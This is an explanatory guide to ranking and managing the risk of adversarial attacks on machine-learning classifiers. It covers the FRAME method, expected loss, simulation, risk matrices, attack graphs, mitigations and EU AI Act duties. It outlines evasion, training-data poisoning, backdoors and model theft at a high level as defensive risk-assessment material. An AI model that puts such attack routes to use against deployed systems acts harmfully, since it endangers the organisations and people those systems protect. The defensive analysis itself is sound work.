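*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method for ranking the attacks on a single machine-learning system. The method is for owners who know their system well but have no expertise in attacks on models. The owner first picks one possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee.

1. The owner answers 33 questions. Eleven are about how much harm different failures would do, 18 are about what the attacker can reach and how the owner trains and checks the model, and four describe the model and its data. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system.
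2. FRAME converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1. For each attack on its list, it multiplies the numbers for everything the attack depends on, which gives the attack's feasibility. It does this once for digital inputs and once for physical objects. It then takes logarithms and rescales them so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. FRAME looks up the success rates that researchers have published for similar attacks on similar systems, again separately for digital and physical attacks.
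4. It combines the owner's severity ratings for each kind of harm that the attack can do into a single number, the impact.
5. It multiplies likelihood by impact, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorts the attacks.

For example, suppose an attack has a rescaled feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.9 when the attacker alters a digital file, and 0.3 and 0.5 when the attacker alters a physical object. The likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The attacker needs only one of the two to work, so the overall likelihood is

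1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.762

Suppose the attack can do two kinds of harm, which the owner rates 0.9 and 0.5 for severity. The impact is

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.95

The score is 10 × 0.762 × 0.95, or about 7.2.

### Two formulas to correct

The impact formula in this example starts with a "1 −" that is missing from the one Shapira and colleagues printed. Their version gives an impact of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and a score of only 0.4. It would also give an attack with the worst possible severity a score of zero and a harmless one the highest impact. They write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, so the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone who builds a spreadsheet from the paper can catch errors like this by entering the most and least severe answers and checking that the most severe ones give the higher score.

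Another formula updates a score after adversarial training. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against the retrained model, so a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes a success rate, so the formula counts success twice. Suppose a purely digital attack succeeded 50% of the time before the training and 40% afterwards. Its likelihood has fallen by a fifth, so the score should fall from 6.0 to 4.8. The formula gives 2.4, and the owner would conclude that the defence had removed most of the risk. The correct update is to recalculate the score with the new success rate.

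### How experts judged the rankings

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were already using. The table shows the results for five of them and leaves out the sixth, which classifies how relevant products are.

| System | Attacker | Top-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of customer reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion by trial and error | 5.98 | 9/10 |
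| Malware filter for email | Outside sender | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Infected phones | Backdoor planted through training data | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product photographs | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Control of a satellite's beams | Infected devices | Evasion by trial and error | 7.39 | 10/10 |

Three experts on attacks against machine learning gave the ratings, which averaged 9 out of 10 across the six systems. The developers and researchers who worked on each system also agreed that FRAME had found the most serious threats.

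These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The experts saw FRAME's ranking first, and people tend to agree with a plausible list they have already seen. They also settled their ratings in a group discussion. The developers had supplied the severity ratings used in the scores, so they were partly judging their own input. A stronger test would have each expert rank the attacks alone before seeing FRAME's list. Nobody compared the scores with real attacks, which would be difficult because so few are on record.

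The experts found that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although an attacker who sends thousands risks detection. Trial and error usually takes many queries, so this omission may have raised the top score in four of the five systems in the table.

### When FRAME gives white-box attacks a score of zero

In at least five of the six systems, FRAME's five highest-ranked attacks were all black-box, partly because the chosen attackers were outsiders. The owner's answers can also remove white-box attacks from the ranking.

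One question is what users learn from the system, and the answers range from full access to no feedback. According to the paper's main text, white-box attacks score zero if the owner answers that users see only decisions. Suppose a company's antivirus program runs on customers' computers. The program displays only "blocked" or "allowed", so the owner would naturally choose "decisions". FRAME would then rule out white-box attacks, even though every customer has the model on disk.

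An appendix gives a better rule: a white-box attack scores zero only if the owner says both that the attacker lacks complete knowledge of the model and that the system doesn't give full access to it. Under this rule, the antivirus company would avoid the mistake if it knew that customers could extract the model. FRAME users should find out which rule the software applies and answer based on what the attacker could obtain, regardless of what the screen shows.

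Zero is also the wrong score for a model that is hard to steal. A bank may think there is only a 2% chance that a criminal gets its fraud model this year, but if that happens, the loss could be large. The bank can run FRAME twice, once for an ordinary customer and once for a criminal who has the model, and record the 2% next to the second set of scores.

### Borrowed success rates and a relative scale

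FRAME takes its success rates from papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences. A language model extracted the figures, with an average accuracy of 0.8 across 50 records that Shapira and colleagues checked by hand. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%, so owners of classifiers in other fields will find fewer close matches.

If FRAME finds no exact match, it relaxes the criteria in stages and takes a weighted average. Suppose the closest attacks succeeded 30% of the time and have a weight of 2, while looser matches succeeded 90% of the time and have a weight of 1. The estimate is

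(2 × 30% + 1 × 90%) / 3 = 50%

The looser matches have raised the estimate by 20 percentage points, even though they may come from a different kind of system.

Published success rates can also be far too high for a commercial product, as Wang and colleagues found with road signs. An owner who used the published average for those attacks would have overestimated the likelihood almost eightfold. Owners should therefore replace the published rate with one from a test of their own system as soon as they have it.

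Rescaling feasibility causes a different problem, because each attack's value depends on which others are on the list. Suppose one attack has a raw feasibility of 0.5 and a second has 0.05. If these are the most and least feasible attacks, the second gets 0. If the list also includes an impossible attack, with a feasibility of zero, the second attack's value rises, even though its raw feasibility is still 0.05. The size of the rise depends on a small constant that FRAME adds to every feasibility before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. With a constant of 0.001, the second attack gets 0.63, and with a constant of 0.000001 it gets 0.82.

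The most feasible attack on the list always gets a feasibility of 1, however hard it is. If a company made every attack ten times harder, its FRAME scores might therefore barely change. The scores are useful for deciding which attacks on one system to examine first, but a 7 for an email filter and a 5 for a car doesn't mean that the filter is the greater danger.

### Comparing systems by expected loss

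Money allows a comparison between systems. The assessor multiplies the number of attempts expected in a year by the share that succeed and by the cost of each success:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × cost per success

Suppose a company is responsible for three classifiers. It sells a malware detector that runs on customers' machines, operates a delivery robot that detects pedestrians, and checks card payments for fraud on its own servers. The figures in this example are invented.

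| System | Attempts a year | Success rate | Cost per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detector | 50 | 60% | $40,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Robot's pedestrian detector | 0.02 | 30% | $20 million | $120,000 |
| Card-fraud model | 2,000 | 5% | $500 | $50,000 |

The malware detector ranks first, although the fraud model has by far the most attempts and the robot has by far the highest cost per success. Ranking by attack success rate alone would also have put the malware detector first, but it would have rated the robot half as serious as the detector, when the robot's expected loss is only a tenth of the detector's.

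Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The company can count attempts on its fraud model from its own records, but the figure of 0.02 attempts a year on the robot, or one every 50 years, is little more than a guess. If the true rate could be ten times lower or higher, the robot's expected loss could be anywhere from $12,000 to $1.2 million, a range that a table showing only $120,000 leaves out. The robot comes last at the bottom of that range and ties with the malware detector at the top.

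Waiting for more data won't settle the matter soon. Even at the highest rate, 0.2 attempts a year, there is a 14% chance of no attempts in ten years. The company would learn more by testing the success rate or finding out whether the robot's other sensors would stop it in time.

The middle of a range like this is also lower than the average, because the high rates raise the average more than the low rates reduce it. Suppose the company considers each tenfold step in the range equally likely, so that the rate is as likely to lie between 0.002 and 0.02 as between 0.02 and 0.2. The average rate is then about 0.043, and the expected loss is about $258,000, more than twice the central estimate. An assessor who reports only the central figure will tend to understate poorly understood risks.

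### Worst cases

The malware detector's losses would be similar from year to year. With 50 independent attempts a year, the company would usually see between 23 and 37 successes, costing $0.9 million to $1.5 million in total. Attacks on the robot will probably cost nothing this year, but a single success would cost $20 million. A company with $5 million in reserve could pay for the malware losses every year but might not survive one successful attack on the robot.

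Simulation can show this difference. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from ranges for attack likelihood and impact to produce a distribution of possible losses. For each simulated year of the robot's use, the computer would draw a random attempt rate from the range, then a random number of attempts at that rate, and give each attempt a 30% chance of success.

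With the range described above, about 1.3% of simulated years would include a successful attack. The 95th percentile of the yearly loss, a common summary, would therefore be zero, while the 99th would be $20 million. If the company fixed the attempt rate at its central value of 0.02, only 0.6% of years would include a success, and even the 99th percentile would be zero. So managers should see the size of the worst loss and its probability as well as a percentile. Simulating more years also can't improve the estimates that go into the simulation, such as a guess about the attempt rate.

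The malware detector's worst case may be more severe than it appears in the table. The calculation is based on 50 independent attempts, but all the customers share one model. At $40,000 per customer, a single attack that reached 1,000 customers before the company could send out a fix would cause a $40 million loss. The assessor should therefore write down a worst plausible event for every system, including those whose losses look routine.

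### A separate rule for loss of life

Expected loss is the same for a dollar lost to malware and a dollar paid after a death. In the example, the malware detector scores ten times higher than the robot, although only the robot is likely to kill anyone. The $20 million might cover compensation, legal costs and lost sales, but it doesn't make up for a death. The pedestrian also gets no benefit from the company's decision to accept the risk.

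The company can deal with this by setting a limit on the yearly probability that an attack kills someone, and applying it before ranking anything by money. Suppose one in ten successful attacks on the robot would be fatal. The yearly probability of a death is

0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06%

or between 0.006% and 0.6% across the range of attempt rates. If the limit were 0.01% a year, the central estimate would exceed it and the low one wouldn't. For a possible death, the company should use the high estimate, because the uncertainty comes from its own lack of knowledge and other people would bear the cost of a mistake. The robot would then need attention even though the malware detector loses more money. The law may impose a stricter limit than the company would choose.

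Every safety budget puts a price on life in practice, so one could object that an explicit figure is more honest. That objection supports comparing costs when choosing between two ways of protecting pedestrians, since the same money might prevent more deaths if spent elsewhere, but it doesn't justify letting savings on card fraud offset a danger to people in the street. A limit is also more workable than treating every risk to life as infinitely bad, because the company could never reduce the risk to zero.

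### Risk matrices and their faults

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or a colour. In a simple version, the bands on each side are numbered from 1 to 3, and a cell's rating is its likelihood number multiplied by its severity number.

For the three systems, suppose that fewer than 0.1 successful attacks a year counts as rare (1), up to 10 as occasional (2), and more than 10 as frequent (3). A cost below $10,000 is minor (1), up to $1 million is serious (2), and anything higher is severe (3).

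| System | Successes a year | Cost per success | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detector | 30 (frequent, 3) | $40,000 (serious, 2) | 6 | $1,200,000 |
| Robot's pedestrian detector | 0.006 (rare, 1) | $20 million (severe, 3) | 3 | $120,000 |
| Card-fraud model | 100 (frequent, 3) | $500 (minor, 1) | 3 | $50,000 |

The robot and the fraud model both have a rating of 3. At the robot's highest attempt rate, attacks on it would succeed 0.06 times a year. That still counts as rare, so its rating would stay at 3 even though its expected loss would rise to 24 times that of the fraud model. Cox (2008) calls this range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* His mathematical analysis found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

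A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose an attack on a train's obstacle detector happens 0.09 times a year and costs $50 million, while an attack on a spam filter happens 11 times a year and costs $11,000. The matrix scores the train attack 3 and the spam filter attack 6, but the expected annual loss is $4.5 million for the train and $121,000 for the spam filter. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses a similar reversal from Cox's work, in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks two fuel-leakage hazards. The paper argues for replacing matrices with quantitative methods.

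Cox warns that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because a manager who follows the ratings may make worse decisions than one who chooses at random. Attacks on classifiers often fit this pattern, since fraudsters try thousands of small payments, while an attack on a vehicle would be rare and possibly fatal. Cox adds that assessors have to interpret the bands for themselves, so two of them may give opposite ratings to the same risks.

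Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices on his own website. He accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, but he values them for keeping a workshop on track and prompting discussion, which he considers sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a fair reason to use a matrix in a meeting. Cox's objection to using the ratings to divide a budget still applies, because a rating doesn't show how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

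An organisation that wants to keep its matrix can improve it by adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them, provided each band is ten times higher than the one below. Adding the band numbers is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so a risk that is one band more frequent and one band less severe correctly keeps the same total. Two risks with the same total can still differ almost a hundredfold, so the organisation should also write the original estimates in each cell.

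### Attack graphs

Unlike these methods, an attack graph shows how an attacker would reach the model. It maps the steps an intruder could take through a network and the conditions each step requires. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) adds rules for machine learning to MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds such graphs from network scans and databases of software flaws. Under these rules, for example, an attacker knows the model if it is public or if they can read its file on the machine that stores it.

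The assessor gives each step a likelihood. For an ordinary software flaw, Bitton and colleagues use 0.71 if it is easy to exploit, 0.61 if it is of medium difficulty, and 0.35 if it is hard. When an attack needs several steps, the assessor multiplies their likelihoods, and then multiplies the result by the impact to get the risk. They compared two ways of making a model on a company's network misclassify an input:

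- A black-box attacker queries the prediction service directly. With a likelihood of about 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, the risk is 0.2.
- An intruder breaks into the web server, exploits a flaw in the database of training data, and poisons the model. The likelihood is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15. With an impact of 0.66, the risk is 0.1.

The direct attack ranks higher even though poisoning would do twice the harm, because poisoning requires two break-ins first.

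An assessor can use the same method for a white-box route. Suppose an intruder could copy a bank's fraud model by exploiting an easy flaw in the web server and then a medium one in the machine that stores the model. The likelihood is 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.43. A contractor also keeps a backup copy on a server with a hard flaw, which gives 0.35. The likelihood that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − 0.43) × (1 − 0.35) = 0.63

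A risk of 0.35 remains if the bank only repairs its web server, and 0.43 if it only deletes the contractor's copy. Neither measure reduces the risk much alone, but together they close both routes, which a list of separately scored flaws wouldn't show.

The formula for alternative routes is valid only if they are independent, so it overstates the likelihood if both start with the same flaw. The figures describe how easily someone could exploit a flaw if they tried. A figure of 0.63 therefore doesn't mean a 63% chance of theft this year, and the bank can't multiply it by a loss in dollars to get an expected loss.

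Bitton and colleagues also printed a formula that contradicts their own example. The formula gives a likelihood of 0.35 to machine-learning attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly. The example correctly gives 0.35 to an attack that performs badly. As with FRAME, users should check that each formula moves the score in the right direction before relying on it.

They also asked eight experts to compare features of attacks in pairs and used the answers to score each attack's severity. The experts agreed strongly (0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). The experts considered the deployed model file the hardest thing for an attacker to get, and the highest-scoring attacks were black-box ones that demand little of the attacker. These judgments are reasonable in general but wrong for an app or antivirus program that customers can take apart. An assessor using an attack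 graph can correct for this by making possession of the model file one of the attacker's starting conditions.

### Which method is worth the effort

The methods answer different needs, and an organisation can use a cheap one to decide where a more expensive one is worthwhile.

| Method | What it requires | When it is worth the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A meeting and rough bands | Sorting a long list of systems for the first time |
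| FRAME | A questionnaire for each possible attacker | Finding which attacks on one system to examine, when the owner knows little about them |
| Expected loss with ranges | Estimates of attempts, success and cost | Comparing different systems or deciding how much to spend |
| Simulation | The same estimates, with a distribution for each | Deciding how much money to hold in reserve or how much insurance to buy |
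| Attack graph | An up-to-date inventory of machines, permissions and flaws | Protecting a model that an intruder could reach by several routes |

The company with three classifiers would gain little from an attack graph for its malware detector, because every customer already has the model. An attack graph would be more useful for the fraud model, which sits on the company's own servers. But the expected loss for that model is $50,000 a year, so the company shouldn't spend $200,000 mapping its network for the fraud model alone. If its security team already keeps such a map, adding the model might take only a few days.

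## Deciding what to do about each risk

An organisation can make an attack less likely, less successful or less harmful, or it can accept the risk. Every measure has drawbacks and can fail. The organisation should usually consider measures outside the model first, because many of them also limit the damage from ordinary errors, and some still work when the attacker has the model.

### Giving the model less authority

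An organisation can eliminate the risk of attacks on a classifier by taking it out of the decision. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, advises owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. The guidance covers computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. In the chemical tank example, a float switch prevents an overflow without a classifier.

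If an organization stops using a classifier, whatever replaces it may be worse. For example, a hospital that stops using a classifier to find urgent scans may go back to reading all scans in order of arrival. A patient with a collapsed lung would then have to wait in the queue even when there is no attack.

The organisation can also keep the model but limit what it can decide. For example, the insurer that approves eye operations could let its classifier approve only an examination by an independent doctor, who would then decide about the operation. A clinic that altered a photograph could get its patient an examination, but it would not be paid for surgery unless the doctor approved it.

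A limit on the size of each decision a model can make alone fails if an attacker can combine many small decisions. If a bank lets its model release any payment below €2,500, a thief who can fool the model can send 20 payments of €2,499 and take almost €50,000 from one account. A daily limit on the account's total would stop this.

They also fail if a person has the final say but approves whatever the model recommends. The organisation can check for this by secretly adding wrong recommendations to the queue. If staff overrule only two out of 40, the model is in effect making the decision. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so they have to keep practising.

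CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, but also notes that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A driver with 1.3 seconds to react, for example, is a weak safeguard, and a fixed limit on speed or force may do more to prevent an injury.

### Adding a check that fails for different reasons

A second sensor, a fixed rule or a human reviewer can catch a wrong output before it does harm. Such a check helps less if one attack can defeat both the check and the model.

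Suppose a car's camera misses an obstacle in 10% of attacks, and so does a second sensor. If they fail independently, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness the two share, such as the same software, and defeat both. In the remaining attacks, each sensor fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that both fail is then

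0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The second sensor cuts failures by about half instead of nine-tenths. If every successful attack exploited the shared weakness, both sensors would fail together 10% of the time and the second would add no protection. An attacker who knows the design will look for such a weakness, so two safeguards that fail independently in ordinary use may still fail together under attack.

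Testers can measure the overlap by collecting attacks that defeat one sensor and counting how many also defeat the other. In this example, 10% would do so if the sensors were independent, but the shared weakness raises that to 53%. Testers should also try to design an attack that defeats both.

A distance sensor that can stop the car by itself is a better safeguard than the same sensor feeding data into the model under attack, because feeding several kinds of data into one model doesn't create a separate check. Vassilev and colleagues report that models which combine, say, images and text don't seem to become more robust when developers train them only on ordinary data. An attacker can still defeat them by altering just one kind of input.

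A detector for adversarial examples is usually a weak additional check. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors, and they cite later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly.

Fixed rules are easier to reason about. A bank might hold any payment above £1,000 to a new recipient for a day. This limits the loss even if a thief knows the rule, but a rule that blocks large payments made at 3 a.m. fails as soon as the thief learns about it. The hold also delays honest customers, so the bank has to decide how many complaints it will accept in return for the protection.

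Human reviewers need few enough alarms to take each one seriously. Suppose a plant's anomaly detector checks its readings once a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of checks. Operators will face about 216 false alarms a month, or 2,600 a year. If there is one real attack a year, they may dismiss its alarm as another false one.

Reviewers also need information that the attacker hasn't altered. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. An operator who relies on the same falsified readings as the detector would miss an attack that they can catch by looking into the tank.

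### Restricting who can submit inputs

Even an attacker who has the model needs a way to submit inputs, so Raff and colleagues suggest barriers such as requiring a credit card to sign up or a cryptographic key to send requests. For a system that identifies people by voice, they suggest accepting calls only from phones that customers have registered.

These barriers work better against attackers who have to guess than against those with a copy of the model. Suppose a lender blocks an identity after one suspicious application, and a stolen identity costs £200. A fraudster who has to guess and succeeds 10% of the time spends an average of £2,000 on identities per success, while one who has the model and succeeds 90% of the time spends about £222. Query limits have the same weakness, since an attacker who can test attacks on a copy needs few queries to the real system. Checking identities in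 person is more expensive, but it raises the risk of arrest for both kinds of attacker.

Restricting access does little when anyone can present an input. A carmaker can't control who puts stickers on road signs, and a mail server has to accept messages from strangers. Where the organisation can restrict access, it still has to consider insiders, stolen accounts and people such as the eye clinic's staff, who have permission to submit images and a reason to alter them.

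### Protecting the model and retraining it

Deleting unused copies of a model and letting fewer people read the rest takes little effort. It is one of the best measures for a model that stays on the owner's servers, but one of the weakest for a model inside a product on general sale. Raff and colleagues also suggest marking the copy of the training data in everyday use and keeping the original on a machine with no network connection. The marks may help to prove that a competitor used stolen data, but they don't stop an evasion attack.

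A company that ships a model can make part of the decision on its own servers. For example, an antivirus program could send files that its local model judges safe to a second model on the company's servers. A customer planning an attack would then no longer have a copy of the whole system to test it on. This protection doesn't work when a computer is offline, and sending customers' files to a server may create a privacy problem.

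Retraining can make a stolen copy out of date. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter, which they say can dramatically reduce attack success. If the owner replaces the model every 90 days, an attacker who steals it on a random day has an average of 45 days before the next replacement.

But the old model may be an excellent surrogate for the new one. In the linear example with 100 features, an attack needed the surrogate to have the correct sign for more than 80 weights. If retraining reversed the signs of ten weights, an attacker using the old copy would still lower the new model's score from 0.6 to −0.2, enough for the attack to succeed. If the owner retrains the same kind of model on mostly the same data, the signs that matter may barely change.

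The owner can measure how much protection retraining gives by creating attacks on the old model and testing them on the new one. If 85% still work, retraining has achieved little, and the owner should consider changing the architecture or the features as well. The owner also needs to test each new version for ordinary errors, and customers have to install it before it protects them.

### Using adversarial training

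Adversarial training changes the model so that fewer attacks succeed. Vassilev and colleagues count it among three kinds of defence that have proven resilient. The other two are randomised smoothing and formal verification, in which software tries to prove that no change to an input within a given budget can alter the output. Formal verification doesn't yet scale well to large networks, so adversarial training is often more practical for an organisation with a large image model.

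Robust training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires more computation. Raff and colleagues say that it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, but they cite work from 2018 and 2019. The multiple may be smaller in some cases. If a developer runs ten steps of PGD for each training step, the computer calculates eleven gradients instead of one, so the computation rises about 11-fold. A larger model or more training data would increase it further.

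The model that reaches customers may also be less robust than the one the developer tested. Developers often compress a model for phones and other small devices by storing its numbers less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can reduce robustness, so testers should attack the compressed version. They also report that robust training can make a system less fair. A lender could check for this by comparing error rates across groups of applicants.

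Some fields have less demanding options. Raff and colleagues cite the non-negative networks that Fleshman and colleagues (2019) developed for malware detection. If every weight in a linear classifier is zero or positive, adding content to a file can't lower its "malicious" score, so harmless strings like those that fooled Cylance's product would no longer help an attacker. However, the model can't use signs that a file is harmless, so it may raise more false alarms. An attacker who can remove or disguise the malicious content may still get past it.

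A developer choosing between several models can discard any that is worse than another in both ordinary and robust accuracy. Suppose one model has 95% ordinary accuracy and 20% robust accuracy, a second has 92% and 50%, and a third has 91% and 45%. The developer can discard the third because the second is better on both measures. The choice between the first two depends on how much harm errors on ordinary inputs would do compared with errors under attack.

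### When a robust model pays

Let A be the accuracy of the standard model on ordinary inputs, and let z be the accuracy lost by switching to the robust one. A share p of all decisions are attacks. These succeed at a rate of s₀ against the standard model and s₁ against the robust model. An ordinary error costs cₙ, an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ, and the robust model adds a cost of D per decision for training and computing. The average cost per decision is

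standard model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐps₀

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐps₁ + D

The ordinary errors that both models make cancel out. The robust model is therefore cheaper when

cₐp(s₀ − s₁) > cₙ(1 − p)z + D

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer succeed, and the right side is the cost of additional ordinary errors plus the extra running cost.

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is an attack (p = 0.0001), every attack succeeds against the standard model, and half succeed against the robust one. An ordinary error costs $50, the robust model is three percentage points less accurate, and D is zero. In a million decisions there are 100 attacks, and the robust model stops 50 of them. It also makes about 30,000 extra ordinary errors, which cost $1.5 million. The robust model is therefore worth using only if each induced error costs more than about $30,000 ($1.5 million divided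 by 50).

The threshold changes greatly with the rate of attacks and the loss of accuracy, as the table shows for the same example.

| Share of decisions attacked | Threshold with 1 point of accuracy lost | Threshold with 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

When an audit of 3,000 decisions finds no attacks, attacks probably make up less than one decision in 1,000, but the rate could be much lower. If a robust model loses three points of accuracy, the threshold could therefore be $3,000 or any higher amount, so an organisation whose induced errors cost around $50,000 each still wouldn't know whether the model was worthwhile.

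Training costs raise the threshold most when the model makes few decisions. If robust training adds $400,000 a year and the model makes ten million decisions a year, D is $0.04 and the threshold rises from $30,000 to about $30,800. With only 100,000 decisions a year, D is $4 and the threshold is about $110,000.

Raff and colleagues reach their own break-even rule by making stronger assumptions. They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds, so s₀ = 1. Their text says that every attack on the robust model fails, but their equation charges for those attacks at the robust model's ordinary error rate, so s₁ = 1 − A + z. The difference between the two success rates is then A − z. With equal error costs and no extra running cost, the rule becomes

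p(A − z) = (1 − p)z

The term pz appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

A × p = z

If a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its decisions, an accuracy loss of up to 0.95 percentage points is therefore acceptable. This matches the example Raff and colleagues give.

Two of their printed equations appear to contain mistakes. The second equation has cₙ where the algebra gives cₙz. With equal costs, the printed version would require A × p to equal 1, which is impossible when accuracy and the attack rate are both below 100%. The third equation subtracts the cost of attacks on the robust model instead of adding it. The simplified results they draw from both equations are correct, so it is safer to build a spreadsheet from those results or from the first equation.

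They also write that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate. Their rule implies the opposite, because the loss of accuracy that the owner can accept rises with A.

The success rates in the formula have to reflect what the attacker can do. If a thief tests payments on a copy of the robust model and sends only those that pass, s₀ and s₁ are almost the same. The robust model then saves very little, even if it blocks half of the attacks in a laboratory test.

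The greatest risk on an organisation's list may also not justify a robust model. The malware detector that ranked first among the company's three systems faced 50 attempts a year, of which 60% succeeded, and each success cost $40,000. Suppose a robust version would halve the success rate, saving $600,000 a year, but would be 0.1 percentage points less accurate. If the detector scans 50 million files a year, the robust version would make 50,000 more errors, mostly false alarms. At $20 each, these would cost $1 million, more than the robust version would save. But if it also prevented one $40 million attack on many customers every 50 years, it would save another $800,000 a year on average, bringing the total saving to $1.4 million a year, more than the extra errors would cost.

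This rule is for financial losses. When an attack could kill someone, the organisation should first apply its limit on the yearly probability of a death. If only a robust model meets the limit, the organisation has to use that model or stop using the system.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Accepting a risk makes sense when reducing it would cost more than it saves and the organisation could survive the worst plausible loss. Suppose a company expects to lose $50,000 a year to attacks on a fraud model and would have to spend $80,000 a year to halve that loss. The company is better off accepting the loss and watching for changes. It can't use the same reasoning to accept a risk that other people would be hurt.

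The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to stop the system and be accountable for any loss. This is usually a senior manager of the business that uses the classifier. The model's developer may be too invested in its release, and the assessor shouldn't approve their own estimate. CISA calls for commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the head of information security, and for clear responsibilities among everyone who builds, runs or uses the system.

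The record should show a later reader what the manager knew and why the decision seemed reasonable. An invented record for a bank's fraud detector might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and authority | Fraud detector, version 12; releases payments without human review |
| Risk | A thief with a copy of the model gets stolen money past the detector |
| Risk before measures | Up to 4.5% a year; loss of up to £5 million |
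| Measures and cost | Deleted unused copies and restricted access; one-day hold on large payments to new recipients; £60,000 a year |
| Measures rejected | Robust model, because extra false alarms would cost more than it saved |
| Evidence | Access logs for every copy; test with 200 attacks on version 12; names of testers and date |
| Residual risk | Up to 0.9% a year; loss of up to £1 million |
| Accepted by | Head of payments, for 12 months |
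| Reasons to review sooner | Possible leak, new attack, retraining, higher payment limits |

In this example, the highest expected loss falls from £225,000 a year to £9,000. The reduction depends on the one-day hold, and recording this gives a later manager who wants faster payments a reason to reassess the risk before removing the hold.

An organisation that buys its classifier needs some of this information from the supplier. CISA advises buyers to ask for contracts that describe a product's AI features and let the operator turn them off under stated conditions. It also says suppliers should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action.

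### Which requirements are binding

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the main documents on this subject with legal force. The provision that matters most for evasion, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers have to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Under the article, they can achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, so adversarial training isn't the only way to comply.

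Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't define "appropriate". Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to include accuracy under attack. It also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's behaviour, so it's unclear whether it covers an authorised user, such as a clinic that submits altered photographs. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will fill in the detail.

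The European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The table shows how this affects some of the systems discussed earlier.

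| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Classifier that assesses people's creditworthiness | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Payment-fraud detector | Not as credit assessment, because Annex III exempts fraud detection from that entry |
| Classifier in a medical device that needs outside approval | Yes, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits it where medical-device law gives equal protection |
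| Safety component in factory machinery | Not directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a separate regime |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Not directly, because vehicle law falls under the same separate regime |

The Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change. A robot maker should therefore expect similar duties under that regulation rather than the AI Act.

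Most high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A lender that retrains its model in 2028 should get legal advice on whether the change is significant, because the answer may determine whether Article 15 applies.

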